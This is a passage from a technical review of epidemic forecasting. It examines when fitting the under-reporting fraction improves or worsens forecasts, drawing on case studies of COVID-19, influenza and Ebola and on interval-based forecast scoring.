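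A third possibility is to tie p to the number of tests, T, for example with p(t) = p(0) × (T(t)/T(0))^a. Setting a = 1 makes p proportional to T, and setting a = 0 makes it constant. A value between 0 and 1 allows for extra tests that find fewer infections than the first ones.

Regular changes, such as a weekly pattern, are much easier to estimate than a gradual change in p because they repeat many times during a single outbreak. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, a team in Singapore made real-time forecasts from family doctors' reports of influenza-like illness. The team had not expected consultations to depend so strongly on the day of the week, and this made their predictions worse, especially from Sundays to Mondays. *Real-Time Epidemic Monitoring and Forecasting of H1N1-2009 Using Influenza-Like Illness* reports that they gave weekends a separate rate in mid-July, and that by mid-August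 it was clear that every day needed its own.

A forecast also needs future values of the reporting fraction, p. A random walk carries the latest estimate forward, with uncertainty that widens each week. It can therefore correct the forecast's starting point, but it can't predict a change in reporting such as one caused by a testing centre opening next Monday. A model that ties p to testing needs a forecast of testing as well.

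### Why p and β cannot both vary freely

Each day's count is one number, and it depends on both p and β. A modeller can pick almost any path for p and then find a path for β that reproduces the counts exactly:

1. Divide each day's reports by p(t) to get new infections.
2. Subtract cumulative infections from the population to get S(t), and use the recovery rate to calculate how many people are still infectious, I(t).
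3. Set β(t) = new infections × N/(S(t) × I(t)).

This extends Demongeot and Magal's result for a constant p, and the last step is a standard calculation. *Robust Inverse Reconstruction of Time-Varying Transmission Rates Across Model Structures* (2026) is one of several papers on recovering a changing β from a case or death series.

Reports that grow at 0.05 per day early in an outbreak fit a constant reporting fraction p with a reproduction number of 1.25. They fit equally well with a reproduction number of 1 if p is doubling every two weeks, or 1.5 if p is halving every two weeks. A model in which both p and the transmission rate β follow random walks can still be fitted, but the assumed step sizes largely determine which of the two changes. If the modeller assumes larger steps for β than for p, the fit will show mostly changes in β.

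The spline model of detection fits antibody surveys as well as case counts. An early, thorough attempt shows what happens when a model is fitted to case counts alone.

### COVID-19 in New York and Tennessee

Spannaus, Papamarkou and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring the spread of COVID-19*, fitted SIR and SEIR models to weekly cases in the two states from March to August 2020. The logarithm of β followed a random walk in every model. They compared models with a constant p to models in which p also varied.

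In April, cases in Tennessee dipped slightly. The model with a varying p explained much of the dip by lower reporting, while the model with a constant p explained it by lower transmission. Spannaus and colleagues acknowledge that no evidence shows which explanation is right.

Their estimates of p rose over time in both states, which they attribute to better testing. That is plausible, but their printed equation for p contains a term that raises p regardless of the data. Unless this is a misprint, some of the rise comes from the model. They also estimate about 530,000 infections in New York up to 24 May (interval 403,000 to 900,000), against 383,560 reported cases. This implies a p of about 0.72, which seems high for a period when tests were scarce and nearly half came back positive at the peak.

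The forecasting test was small. Using data up to 30 August, Spannaus and colleagues predicted cases one week ahead with both kinds of model in both states:

| State | Model | Did a varying p improve the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| New York | SIR | No apparent improvement |
| New York | SEIR | Yes |
| Tennessee | SIR | Yes |
| Tennessee | SEIR | Yes |

An improvement here means a narrower interval and an average prediction closer to the reported count. All eight 75 percent intervals, including those with a constant p, contained the reported count. But the forecasts cover only one week in two places, so they are weak evidence that a varying p helps in general. Tennessee changed its definition of an active case on 3 September, in the middle of the forecast week. Spannaus and colleagues attribute the wide Tennessee intervals to this change, but it came after the data ended, so it can't have affected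 the forecasts, only the count used to judge them.

### Weekly surveys and influenza in Australia

Moss, Zarebski and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for Healthcare-Seeking Behaviours and Testing Practices in Real-Time Influenza Forecasts*, took the changes in p from Flutracking, an online survey, rather than from the case counts. Volunteers say every week whether they have had a fever and cough, and those who sought health advice also say whether they had an influenza test.

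Australia had an unusually large influenza season in 2017. The survey shares below come from average weekly counts of between one and 14 tests, so they are rough:

| State and city | Share of ill participants tested, 2016 | Same, 2017 | City's reported cases, 2016 | Same, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, Sydney | 2.8% | 6.4% | 25,613 | 71,752 |
| Victoria, Melbourne | 1.3% | 4.8% | 10,276 | 37,739 |
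| Queensland, Brisbane | 4.0% | 5.9% | 5,844 | 13,365 |
| Western Australia, Perth | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2,399 | 1,087 |

With so few tests, the share would vary a lot from week to week. Moss and colleagues therefore started from each state's 2014 average and updated it with each week's answers. By their formulas, a starting share of 2 percent counts as much as answers from about 195 ill participants, which is roughly one week of responses in New South Wales but three in Queensland. As answers accumulate, each new week counts for less, so the estimate reacts slowly to changes late in a season.

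They then adjusted the probability that an infected person enters the case counts:

p(week) = p(start) × (1 + κ × proportional rise in the share tested)

A κ of 1 means that the general population changes its behaviour as much as the volunteers do, and a κ of 0 keeps p constant. A κ of 1.75 gave the best forecasts for 2014 to 2016, though Moss and colleagues left Perth out when they chose this value. With this κ, a 40 percent rise in the survey share raises p by 70 percent. A slightly different formula applies when the share falls.

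The test was the 2017 season. Each week, an SEIR model produced forecasts for the current week and for the next two, four and six weeks. The score compares how probable the later counts were under the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts:

| City | 2014–2016, used to choose κ | 2017, with κ = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Brisbane | Much better | Much better |
| Melbourne | Much better | Much better |
| Sydney | Little difference | Much better |
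| Perth | Much worse | Worse |

The improvement in 2017 held at all four horizons and was close to the best possible with any κ. A κ of 1 would have helped by a similar amount, so the result does not depend on tuning κ precisely.

Perth's counts came from a public laboratory, and 40 to 60 percent of the cases were in hospital. Severely ill people get tested regardless of publicity about influenza, so a survey of mild illness was a poor guide to Perth's reporting fraction. The share tested in Western Australia also barely changed, so adjusting for it may have added only noise.

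Until the end of July 2017, the team's real-time forecasts predicted peaks in early August, about as large as those in earlier years, and experts agreed. The surveys implied that p was higher, and so that the same number of reports represented fewer past infections, which points to a later and larger peak. Moss and colleagues conclude that the survey would have given advance warning of such a peak.

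This is the strongest of the three tests, because it fixed κ before scoring the new season. It used the case counts as they stood after the season, though, so it was not quite a real-time test. The score also averages the weekly probability ratios before taking a logarithm, so one very good week can dominate. If the adjusted forecasts were ten times worse in nine weeks and a thousand times better in the tenth, the average would be about 100, which counts as very strong evidence in their favour.

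### Detection rates and influenza in Alberta

*The tale of two assumptions* (2025) uses an SIR model with three age groups to compare constant and time-dependent detection rates for seasonal influenza in Alberta, Canada, over the three seasons from 2016 to 2019. The time-dependent rate follows the usual course of a season and is based on laboratory-confirmed cases as a share of people who saw a doctor for influenza or received antivirals. For adults under 65, the average rate used for the 2016–17 forecasts rises from 0.4 percent at the start of the season to about 15 percent in the last week of December.

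In the retrospective fits, which used a whole season's data, both versions matched the case counts accurately, but their estimates of the number of infections per detected case differed significantly. Marie Varughese reports in her talk on the work, *Incorporating Health Seeking Behaviour in a Deterministic Model for Influenza*, that the final size of the epidemic also differed. In the two younger age groups, the transmission rates were 9 to 20 percent lower with time-dependent detection. The apparent-growth formula predicts a difference in this direction, because a constant-p model can fit the growth in cases from rising detection only with a higher transmission rate. But among people aged 65 and over, the rates were about the same or higher with time-dependent detection.

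The two versions differed significantly when they forecast from only the first part of each season. The time-dependent version accurately predicted the timing of the peak four weeks in advance. Good fits to past seasons had not shown which version would forecast better.

Some of this advantage may have little to do with detection. Early in a season, many people who see a doctor for suspected influenza have another virus. The share of these patients who are confirmed cases therefore rises partly because influenza is spreading, so the detection curve also contains information about when influenza usually peaks. A constant-p model with the same knowledge of past seasons would have been a fairer comparison. The starting dates were also chosen by counting back from the actual peak, which a forecaster can't do in real time.

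The approach is now in regular use. The University of Alberta's *2025-2026 Respiratory Virus Projections for Alberta* (2026) include trends in health behaviour and plot new cases against earlier forecasts, but give no comparison with a constant-p model. In *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Using Google Trends and Health-Seeking Behavior*, Donglin Han supplies future values by using machine learning to predict how people will seek care, then using that prediction in the SIR model. Han reports better accuracy, especially around the peak.

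### Changing p is not the same as low p

Moss and colleagues give good evidence that measuring changes in testing can improve forecasts, at least where the survey and the case counts cover similar patients. The studies from the United States and Alberta provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. But none of the three includes a model that assumes complete reporting (p = 1). Their constant-p models already allow for missed infections, so the studies can't show whether setting p below 1 improves forecasts.

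During the growth phase, changes in reporting distort the estimated growth rate by (dp/dt)/p, which stays the same if p is multiplied by a constant. A rise in p from 0.05 to 0.1 therefore distorts the growth rate as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 over the same period. A forecaster who knows that detection has doubled can correct for it without knowing how many infections the counts miss. An antibody survey that gives the right p for March does not correct for a change in testing in April.

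## When does fitting the fraction improve forecasts?

Fitting the reporting fraction, p, should improve a forecast if unreported infections will noticeably reduce the number of susceptible people before the date being forecast, and if p can be estimated from the case counts. Direct tests seem to be scarce. In one test, on Ebola in West Africa, a fitted correction gave much better forecasts once growth slowed, though probably for reasons that had little to do with reporting.

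### A fair comparison

The cleanest way to test whether fitting the reporting fraction, p, improves forecasts is to run the same model twice, once with p fixed at 1 and once with p fitted. Both versions need the same compartments, infectious period, noise distribution and data, and the transmission rate, β, must be equally free to change in both. If β is more flexible in the corrected version, a better forecast could be due to either difference.

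The test should also imitate real forecasting. In a rolling-origin test, the modeller goes back to a date during the outbreak, fits both versions to the data up to that date and forecasts from there, then moves forward a week and repeats the process. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) does this for London's first COVID-19 wave, though it compares two fitting methods rather than two values of p. It refits both every week from mid-March 2020 and forecasts weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. Ideally, each fit uses the counts as published by that date, because later revisions contain information that forecasters didn't have.

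To be comparable, the versions of the model with and without a fitted reporting fraction p must forecast the same quantity, such as weekly reported cases. Growth, slowdown and decline need separate scores, because the two versions should forecast almost the same thing early in the growth phase, and a test made up mostly of those weeks would make p seem not to matter. One outbreak is a small sample however long it lasts, because a model that misjudges the slowdown will be wrong for several weeks in a row.

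### Scoring a forecast

Many forecasters give a median and several intervals, such as a range that should contain the outcome 95 percent of the time. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score forecasts of this kind. The weighted interval score penalises a forecast for the distance between its median and the outcome, for wide intervals and for intervals that miss. With 50, 80 and 95 percent intervals, it is:

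score = (0.5 × |outcome − median| + the penalties for the three intervals) / 3.5

penalty for an interval = (α/2) × width + distance from the interval to the outcome

Here α is the chance that the outcome falls outside the interval, so it is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 for the three intervals. The distance is zero if the interval contains the outcome. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the forecast. If a forecaster gives a single number, the score equals the absolute error.

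Suppose two forecasters both expect 1,000 cases next week, but one is more confident:

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% interval | 900–1,100 | 800–1,200 |
| 80% interval | 800–1,200 | 600–1,400 |
| 95% interval | 700–1,300 | 400–1,600 |
| Score if there are 1,000 cases | 30 | 60 |
| Score if there are 1,400 cases | 259 | 174 |

With 1,400 cases, the narrow forecast's median contributes 0.5 × 400 = 200. The 50 percent interval contributes 0.25 × 200 + 300 = 350, and the other two intervals contribute 240 and 115. The total is 905, and dividing by 3.5 gives 259.

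A model that treats the reporting fraction p as uncertain will often have wider prediction intervals than one that fixes p at 1. If the second model's intervals are too narrow, the wider ones can score better even when the median is no closer to the outcome. A useful test would report the error of the median and how often the intervals contained the outcome, as well as the score.

### How much the phase matters

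Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) used this score in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* to evaluate about 9.7 million forecasts made by 24 teams for one to four weeks ahead. They compared each model with a baseline whose median forecast was always the latest weekly count. Only seven of the 22 models that forecast for states and territories beat the baseline.

Lopez and colleagues used the estimated reproduction number to classify each week in each state as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir (a low point between waves). Most models did worst when cases were rising, and next worst when they were falling. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95 percent intervals contained the reported count less than half the time. Models also forecast rising cases more often for weeks that turned out to be peaks than for weeks when cases were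 still increasing.

The teams generally forecast too few cases during increases and too many during decreases. If two models match the current growth rate, the one with more hidden infections will forecast fewer cases, because it runs out of susceptible people sooner. Lowering the reporting fraction p might therefore have made the typical error larger during increases and smaller during decreases, and an average over both phases could show no effect.

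The raw score also rises with the number of cases, so a simple average mostly reflects the largest waves. Lopez and colleagues adjusted for this when they compared phases.

Their results can't show whether correcting for under-reporting helped, because the models differed in many ways and some teams described their methods only briefly. Lopez and colleagues recommend ablation studies, which remove one feature of a model at a time. One such study would fix the reporting fraction p at 1 in a model that normally fits it.

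### When the correction should help

The city of one million from the earlier examples shows how large the benefit could be. The true p is 0.1, β is 0.4 and the recovery rate, γ, is 0.2 per day, and susceptible depletion is the only thing that slows the epidemic. A forecaster assumes complete reporting and adjusts β until the model matches today's reports and their current growth rate. Running both epidemics forward gives approximately:

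| Cumulative reports today | Daily reports in 7 days | Forecast with p = 1 | Daily reports in 14 days | Forecast with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 81 | 310 | 320 |
| 1,000 | 730 | 760 | 2,100 | 2,900 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 8,900 |
| 10,000 | 3,300 | 4,400 | 3,000 | 10,400 |

At 100 reports, the assumption about the reporting fraction p makes almost no difference to either forecast. Both models start from the same daily count and growth rate, and even after two weeks fewer than 2 percent of people have caught the disease. At 10,000 reports, the two-week forecast with p = 1 is three and a half times too high.

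The row for 1,000 reports is the most difficult case for a forecaster, because knowing p would improve the forecast but fitting it to case counts would not yet do so. Only 1 percent of the city has been infected, which is too few to estimate p from the counts. But about 13 percent will have been infected two weeks later, and a forecast that ignores this is about a third too high. The forecast depends on depletion by the target date, whereas a fit can only use the depletion that has already happened.

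The choice of what to forecast matters even earlier in the epidemic. When 100 cases have been reported, the number of infectious people will peak in about 37 days, but the model that assumes complete reporting puts the peak 49 days away. Its two-week forecast is nearly right, but its forecast of the final case count is ten times too high. Estimating total infections requires a value for the reporting fraction p at every stage, even when forecasting reported cases does not.

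These gains depend on many infections being missing from the counts. If p were 0.8, 10,000 reports would mean only 1.25 percent of the city had been infected, and correcting for unreported infections would change little. Estimating p from case counts also requires a known population size and level of prior immunity, a stable p and β, and depletion of susceptible people that has already begun to slow the epidemic.

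Low reporting also makes the correction harder. *Estimating efficacy of measles supplementary immunization activities via discrete-time modeling* (2020) simulated measles epidemics with different reporting rates, estimated the rate along with the rest of the model, and forecast infections two years ahead. Forecast error fell sharply as the true reporting rate rose, then levelled off. Modelling the missing cases did not fully make up for the missing data. The study had no version with p = 1, so it can't show how much the correction helped.

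### Three detection ratios in Germany

A simulation of COVID-19 in Germany shows that the choice of p can seem not to matter at first but later change the forecast. Fuhrmann and Barbarossa (2020), in *The significance of case detection ratios for predictions*, ran an age-structured model with average detection ratios of about 40, 10 and 2.5 percent. They calibrated it to reported cases and deaths up to 24 April 2020.

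Before 20 April, all three versions gave similar numbers of detected cases. On that date Germany began to relax its lockdown, and Fuhrmann and Barbarossa simulated four possible continuations:

| What happens after 20 April | Detection of 40% or 10% | Detection of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions partly relaxed | Second peak | No second peak |
| Same, and people gradually become less careful | Second peak | No second peak |
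| Same as the first, with stricter isolation of cases and their contacts | Epidemic subsides | Subsides faster |
| Restrictions stay in place | Subsides within months | Little difference |

The detection ratio made the most difference where the reproduction number was close to 1. Germany had about 150,000 reported cases at the time, in a population of 83 million. If 40, 10 or 2.5 percent of infections were detected, then about 0.5, 2 or 7 percent of the population had been infected, respectively. If the relaxed rules would have given a reproduction number of 1.05 in a fully susceptible population, these prior infections reduce it to about 1.045, 1.03 or 0.97. The epidemic shrinks only in the last case, where the number is below 1. With the lockdown still in place, the number was low enough for the epidemic to shrink at every detection ratio.

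The versions with a second peak also predicted many more deaths. Fuhrmann and Barbarossa chose the detection ratios instead of fitting them, assumed the effects of the relaxed rules, and did not compare the projections with later data. The study shows how sensitive a forecast can be to p, but it doesn't test whether fitting p would have improved the forecast.

### Ebola in West Africa

In *Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014-2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*, Eisenberg, Eisenberg and colleagues (2015) ran the same model with and without a fitted correction. Their model divides the illness into an early and a late stage and includes transmission at funerals. It multiplies the modelled cases and deaths by a factor k, which combines the reporting fraction with the share of the population at risk.

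They fitted the model to data up to the first day of each month from July to December 2014, and each time forecast the next two months. One version estimated k and the other fixed it at 1. Both also estimated the transmission rate and the share of cases that were fatal, with all other parameters fixed at the same values. These are the results for Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone combined, with the effective population that each k implies:

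| Data up to | Fitted k | Effective population | Forecasts for the next two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 0.26 | 5.8 million | Similar |
| 1 August | 0.31 | 6.9 million | Similar |
| 1 September | 0.38 | 8.4 million | Similar |
| 1 October | 0.0018 | 40,000 | Better with k fitted |
| 1 November | 0.0018 | 40,000 | Better with k fitted |
| 1 December | 0.0015 | 33,000 | Better with k fitted |

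The results follow the pattern the theory predicts. During exponential growth, the reporting fraction k had little effect on the forecasts. Once the data began to show a slowdown, the fitted k fell by a factor of about 200, and the model using it captured the downturn in cases and deaths. The model with k = 1 kept forecasting too many of both.

However, k can't have been the reporting fraction. The three countries had about 22 million people and had reported more than 27,000 cases by June 2015. If 0.18 percent of infections had been reported, about 15 million people would have had Ebola.

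Eisenberg and colleagues also tried k = 1/2.5, from an outside estimate that 40 percent of cases were reported. Correcting for this plausible level of under-reporting did not improve the forecasts, which were very similar to those with k = 1, as one would expect. At that reporting rate, 27,000 reports would represent about 68,000 infections, or 0.3 percent of the population, which is far too few for depletion of susceptible people to slow the epidemic.

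The fitted k helped because it limited how large the modelled epidemic could grow. With k = 1, the model had a constant β and a population of millions, so its epidemic could not slow down. By the final-size formula, the values of k fitted in October and December imply totals of roughly 29,000 and 24,000 reported cases, both close to the actual total. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that k stood in for interventions, changes in behaviour and immunity, all of which can shrink the population at risk. A model with complete reporting and a falling β might have forecast the downturn just as well.

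In Sierra Leone, cases were still growing exponentially through November, and k stayed fairly high in the fits up to then. The country's forecasts were similar with and without k. The last forecast was too high even with k fitted, because the data did not yet show a slowdown.

The evidence has other limits. Eisenberg and colleagues compared the forecasts by plotting them, without scoring them. They fitted cumulative counts by least squares, which can make estimates look more certain than they are. They used cumulative counts because those were the figures being reported, and because revisions would have made some daily differences negative.

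The data up to 1 October also left k very uncertain. In a separate analysis, Eisenberg and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations of k and the other parameters, with k ranging from 0.001 to 1 for the three countries combined. All fit the data well, but their forecasts ranged from an early slowdown to continued exponential growth. The very best fits had a low k and forecast the slowdown. Reporting the full range would have been more honest but would have made the forecast much less useful.

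### COVID-19 in India

Comparisons between different models are more common, but they can't isolate the effect of p. In the study of India by Purkayastha and colleagues, four of the five models forecast reported cases for the last weeks of 2020, when the first wave was declining. The four were SAPHIRE, SEIR-fansy, a fitted growth curve, and eSIR, an extended SIR model that treats the counts as complete.

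The errors below are for cumulative reported cases from 16 October to 31 December. The last column is the difference between each model's projected totals for 31 October and 31 December:

| Model | Estimates unreported infections? | Error | New reported cases in November and December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth curve | No | 6.9% | 4.6 million |
| eSIR | No | 6.6% | 6.5 million |
| SAPHIRE | Yes | 2.3% | 1.1 million |
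| SEIR-fansy | Yes | 2.3% | 2.5 million |
| Reported | – | – | 2.1 million |

SAPHIRE and SEIR-fansy, the two models with unreported infections, did better than both models without them. But SAPHIRE forecast only about half of the new cases, while SEIR-fansy forecast about 17 percent too many. Scoring the models on total cases hides this difference, because more than eight million cases had already been reported by the end of October. A model could therefore be badly wrong about new cases and still have a small percentage error.

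SEIR-fansy was also only slightly more accurate than eSIR at forecasting the number of active reported cases, with an error of 35 percent compared with 38 percent. But it correctly forecast that active cases would decline, whereas eSIR forecast a rise.

The flexible transmission rate β in SAPHIRE and SEIR-fansy may explain their advantage, whether or not the models include unreported infections. Rerunning either model with the reporting fraction p fixed at 1 would be a fair test.

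### COVID-19 in South Africa

In South Africa, one model with unreported infections beat eSIR and another did much worse. Gu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 PREDICTION IN SOUTH AFRICA*, fitted three models to data up to 31 December 2020, during the country's second wave, and forecast cumulative reported cases for January. The third model, eSEIRD, is their own extension of eSIR with unreported infections. They ran the models under two assumptions about the share of infections reported at the start of the epidemic:

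| Model | Assumed share reported at the start | Error, 1–15 January | Error, 1–31 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSIR | Not used | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| SAPHIRE | 10% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| SAPHIRE | 25% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| eSEIRD | 10% | 28.4% | 35.5% |
| eSEIRD | 25% | 23.3% | 30.5% |

The eSEIRD model already fitted the last two months of 2020 poorly. It estimated p at about 9 percent or less throughout, and predicted that total infections would level off at around 70 percent of the population. Because the epidemic was nearly over in the model, it forecast only about 40,000 new reported cases in January, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

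SAPHIRE forecast cases better when Gu and colleagues assumed 25 percent initial reporting, but this doesn't mean its estimates of the reporting fraction p were better. For June to mid-August, the fitted p was 1.7 percent under one assumption about initial reporting and 94.5 percent under the other. If transmission continued as under the loosest restrictions, the two versions implied that 43 million or 11 million of the 58 million people would have been infected by the end of February.

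Surveys of blood donors in mid-January found antibodies in 32 to 63 percent of people in four provinces. The version with the more accurate case forecasts implied that only 18 percent of the country would have been infected six weeks later, less than the surveys had already found in any of the four provinces. The other version implied 75 percent. Choosing between them by forecast error would have meant picking a model that greatly underestimated past infections.

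### Hidden infections or late diagnoses?

Some models include undiagnosed people without having a reporting fraction. *A knowledge transfer model for COVID-19 predicting and non-pharmaceutical intervention simulation* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) added an undiagnosed group to an SIR model and reported that the result was more precise than the ordinary version. In its equations, people leave the undiagnosed group only when they become confirmed cases, so every infection is eventually reported. The model therefore represents a delay in diagnosis with p equal to 1, and its result is not evidence for correcting under-reporting.

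Wang and colleagues also started the model with a susceptible population much smaller than the national population. To set its size, they first ran an SIR model with an assumed sequence of reproduction numbers and used the size of the resulting outbreak. The smaller population limits how large the epidemic can become, as k does in the Ebola model, and may account for much of the improvement.

### Tests that would settle more

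Several other studies come close to a direct comparison. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* fits the same model with and without under-reporting, but compares estimates of β, not forecasts. *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* scores forecasts, but all three of its models allow for unreported cases.

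None of the comparisons on real data scored forecasts of the peak date or an outbreak's final size, so the claim that fitting p should help most with those targets rests on theory and simulation. A direct test could use the archived US COVID-19 forecasts and case counts, which cover several waves in every state. It would compare three versions of one model: p fixed at 1, p fitted, and p fixed at 1 with a β that can fall as cases rise. The third version is needed because the Ebola results suggest that fitting p can improve forecasts simply by allowing the predicted growth in cases to slow.

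## When does fitting the fraction make forecasts worse?

Fitting the reporting fraction, p, worsens forecasts most when something other than the depletion of susceptible people slows an epidemic. A model with a constant transmission rate, β, can then match the slowdown only with a very low p, and may wrongly forecast the epidemic's end. Fitting can also worsen forecasts when the counts barely constrain p, or when the best fit lies at the edge of the range the modeller allowed. A correction that was right one month can be wrong the next, whether fitted or taken from outside evidence.

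### Changes in behaviour

People often reduce their contacts when they hear that others are dying. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, studied what happens to a model that leaves this out. They used daily COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from 1 March to 1 July 2020, and fitted one model with a constant β and three in which β falls as deaths rise. The simplest of the three is:

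β(t) = β(0) × exp(−ζ × deaths per day)

The parameter ζ measures how strongly people react. If ζ is 0.05, ten deaths a day reduce transmission to 61 percent of its normal level, and 50 deaths a day reduce it to 8 percent.

The models do not contain p, but they include a death rate among infectious people that plays much the same role, because a lower death rate means more infections for each death. Pant and colleagues also estimated this rate and allowed it to vary by a factor of 10,000.

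Pant and colleagues' main comparison uses a version in which β falls more steeply with deaths. This version fitted better than the constant-β model in 18 of the 20 places. The constant-β model gave a lower R0 in all 20, with a median difference of 1.26. It also gave a higher share of people infected by the end, by a median of 3 percentage points and by as much as 7.9 points in Wisconsin. They found the same two errors when they fitted the constant-β model to simulated deaths from a population that did change its behaviour, so poor data can't be the whole explanation.

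An earlier version by Pant and colleagues (2025) covered 30 places, and the behavioural models fit better in at least 28 of them. The published version has stricter rules about which places had enough deaths and a complete enough wave, but neither version tests forecasts.

The difference is only 3 percentage points, but the behavioural models also rely on depletion to end the wave. As deaths fall, β returns to its original value, so infections can die out only once the susceptible share is below 1/R0. Pant and colleagues allowed no R0 below 1.2, and in half of the places the behavioural estimate was at least 1.26 above the constant-β one. The behavioural estimate in those places was therefore at least 2.46, so at least 59 percent of people would eventually have to catch the disease. That is hard to believe of the first wave, given the size of the waves that followed.

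In a model where people stay cautious after deaths fall, the wave could end with far fewer infections. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out any lasting effect of past deaths on behaviour.

New York was one of the two places where the constant-β model fitted better. Its deaths rose and fell almost symmetrically, as they would in an epidemic that ran out of susceptible people, even though the state had strict measures and well-documented changes in behaviour. So a good fit with constant β is weak evidence that depletion caused a slowdown.

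Leaving out behaviour can also make forecasts too low from the start. *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (2025) fitted several models, all of which allowed for undetected infections, to simulated epidemics with a brief rise in cases and a long decline. The models without behavioural change gave R0 estimates of about 1 throughout, and when the researchers ran them forward from the beginning, fewer than ten people caught the disease on average.

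### Why a wrong p can work for a few weeks

A short-term forecast depends mainly on today's reports, their growth rate and how quickly that growth rate is falling. The counts contain information about all three, whatever the cause of the slowdown.

In an SIR model with c new reports a day, a share c/(pN) of the population is infected each day, so the growth rate in the number of infectious people falls by about β × c/(pN) per day. In the city of one million with 10,000 cumulative reports, β is 0.4 and c is about 1,400. If p is 0.05, the growth rate falls by 0.4 × 1,400/50,000, or about 0.011 per day. If the real growth rate is falling that fast because people are becoming more careful, the forecast will be roughly right until their behaviour stops changing.

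The Ebola forecasts by Eisenberg and colleagues, which used a correction factor k, show how much forecast performance can differ between the short and long term. For each country, the best fits to data up to 1 October 2014 gave forecasts that were close to the reported cases in October and somewhat further off in November. They also correctly predicted that the epidemic would slow in Liberia and keep growing in Sierra Leone.

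The projected totals in the table come from extending those best fits to the end of the epidemic with the final-size formula. Eisenberg and colleagues did not do this, and warned that forecasting more than one or two months ahead was difficult. The actual totals are from CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016).

| Country | Best k | Effective population | R0 | Implied final count | Actual final count |
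|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 0.0006 | 7,000 | 1.79 | 5,100 | 3,814 |
| Liberia | 0.0024 | 10,300 | 1.81 | 7,600 | 10,678 |
| Sierra Leone | 0.68 | 4.1 million | 1.32 | 1.8 million | 14,124 |

Liberia eventually reported more cases than there were people to infect in the model. For Sierra Leone, the implied total is about 130 times too high, because cases there were still growing exponentially and the data contained no information about what would stop the growth. A forecaster who judged k by the October forecasts would have had no reason to distrust it in either country.

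### Re-estimating β instead

A complete-reporting model (p = 1) can also follow a slowdown if the forecaster re-estimates β from the last week or two of reports. It then forecasts that the current growth rate will continue, reduced only slightly as susceptible people are depleted.

Re-estimating β works better than a falsely low p when people have cut their contacts and then keep them steady, but worse when they are still cutting them. In the example of three outbreaks with the same case counts, the forecast for a week later would be about 3,100 reports a day with the re-estimated β and about 1,700 with the low p. The actual number was 3,100 where contacts held steady and 1,900 where they kept falling. The forecaster therefore needs to judge whether the cause of the slowdown is still getting stronger, which can't be determined from the counts up to that day.

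β also has to be free to change within the series. Re-estimating β each month did not rescue Eisenberg and colleagues' version with k = 1, because a single β had to fit all the data since the spring, and months of exponential growth outweighed a few weeks of slowdown. The estimate stayed between 0.12 and 0.14 per day from July to December.

A β that can take any path has its own problems. *Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Behavioral Change During an Epidemic* (2022) compared three ways of changing β in an outbreak of 316 cases. After fitting each model to the outbreak, the researchers simulated it again from the start:

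| How β changes | Average simulated total (actual total 316) |
|---|---|
| It declines after an intervention | 116 |
| It varies flexibly over time | 471 |
| It falls when cases pass a threshold | 235 |

The flexible version's simulated epidemics also varied hugely. All these simulations are of an outbreak already used to fit the models, so real forecasts would probably have been worse. None of the three models was very accurate, but the threshold model came closest, perhaps because it includes a mechanism for changing β.

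No one seems to have directly tested a complete-reporting model with a recently estimated β against the same model with a fitted p. The case for re-estimating β is based mostly on the mechanism.

### When the counts barely constrain p

Fitting p can make a forecast worse even if depletion is the only thing slowing the epidemic. Suppose the city of one million has a true p of 0.1 and 1,000 cumulative reports. A forecaster who knows β and γ, and has measured the growth rate to within 0.01 per day, can rule out only values of p below about 0.03.

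The table gives the two-week forecast for several values of p in that range. In each row, β is adjusted so that the model matches today's reports and their growth rate.

| p in the model | Forecast of daily reports in 14 days | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,900 | 800 too high |
| 0.3 | 2,700 | 600 too high |
| 0.1 (true value) | 2,100 | – |
| 0.03 | 1,100 | 1,000 too low |

An estimate of the reporting fraction p that is too low causes a larger forecast error than one that is too high by the same factor. If a fit is equally likely to put p at 0.3 or 0.03, its average error is 800 reports a day, which is no better than assuming complete reporting. So in this example, fitting p helps only if the estimate is usually within a factor of about three of the true value.

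A Bayesian forecaster could keep the whole range of p and publish an interval from 1,100 to 2,900. The interval would contain the right answer, but hospital planners would learn little from it, and the weighted interval score penalises wide intervals. If forecasters publish only the best fit, a few noisy counts can move p from one end of the range to the other, so the forecast may more than double from one week to the next without any change in the epidemic.

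### When p settles on a bound

Modellers usually give the fitting software a lowest and highest value for the reporting fraction, p. If the counts contain little information, or if the model is wrong, the best fit may be exactly at one of these limits. The modeller's choice of limit then determines the forecast.

This nearly happened with Ebola in Guinea. For most of their simulations, Eisenberg and colleagues let k range from 0.001 to 1, with the lower limit set at roughly the smallest value that gave good fits. In Guinea smaller values fitted equally well, so they lowered the limit to 0.00025, and the best k was 0.0006. If they had kept the limit at 0.001, the same R0 would have implied a final count of about 8,600 instead of 5,100, and the actual count was 3,814.

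At the lowest possible reporting fraction p, everybody at risk in the model has already caught the disease, so it forecasts that new infections will stop immediately. When p = 1, the corrected model is the same as the complete-reporting model, so the extra parameter does not improve the fit. The COVID-19 estimate of p for Missoula County was close to 1.

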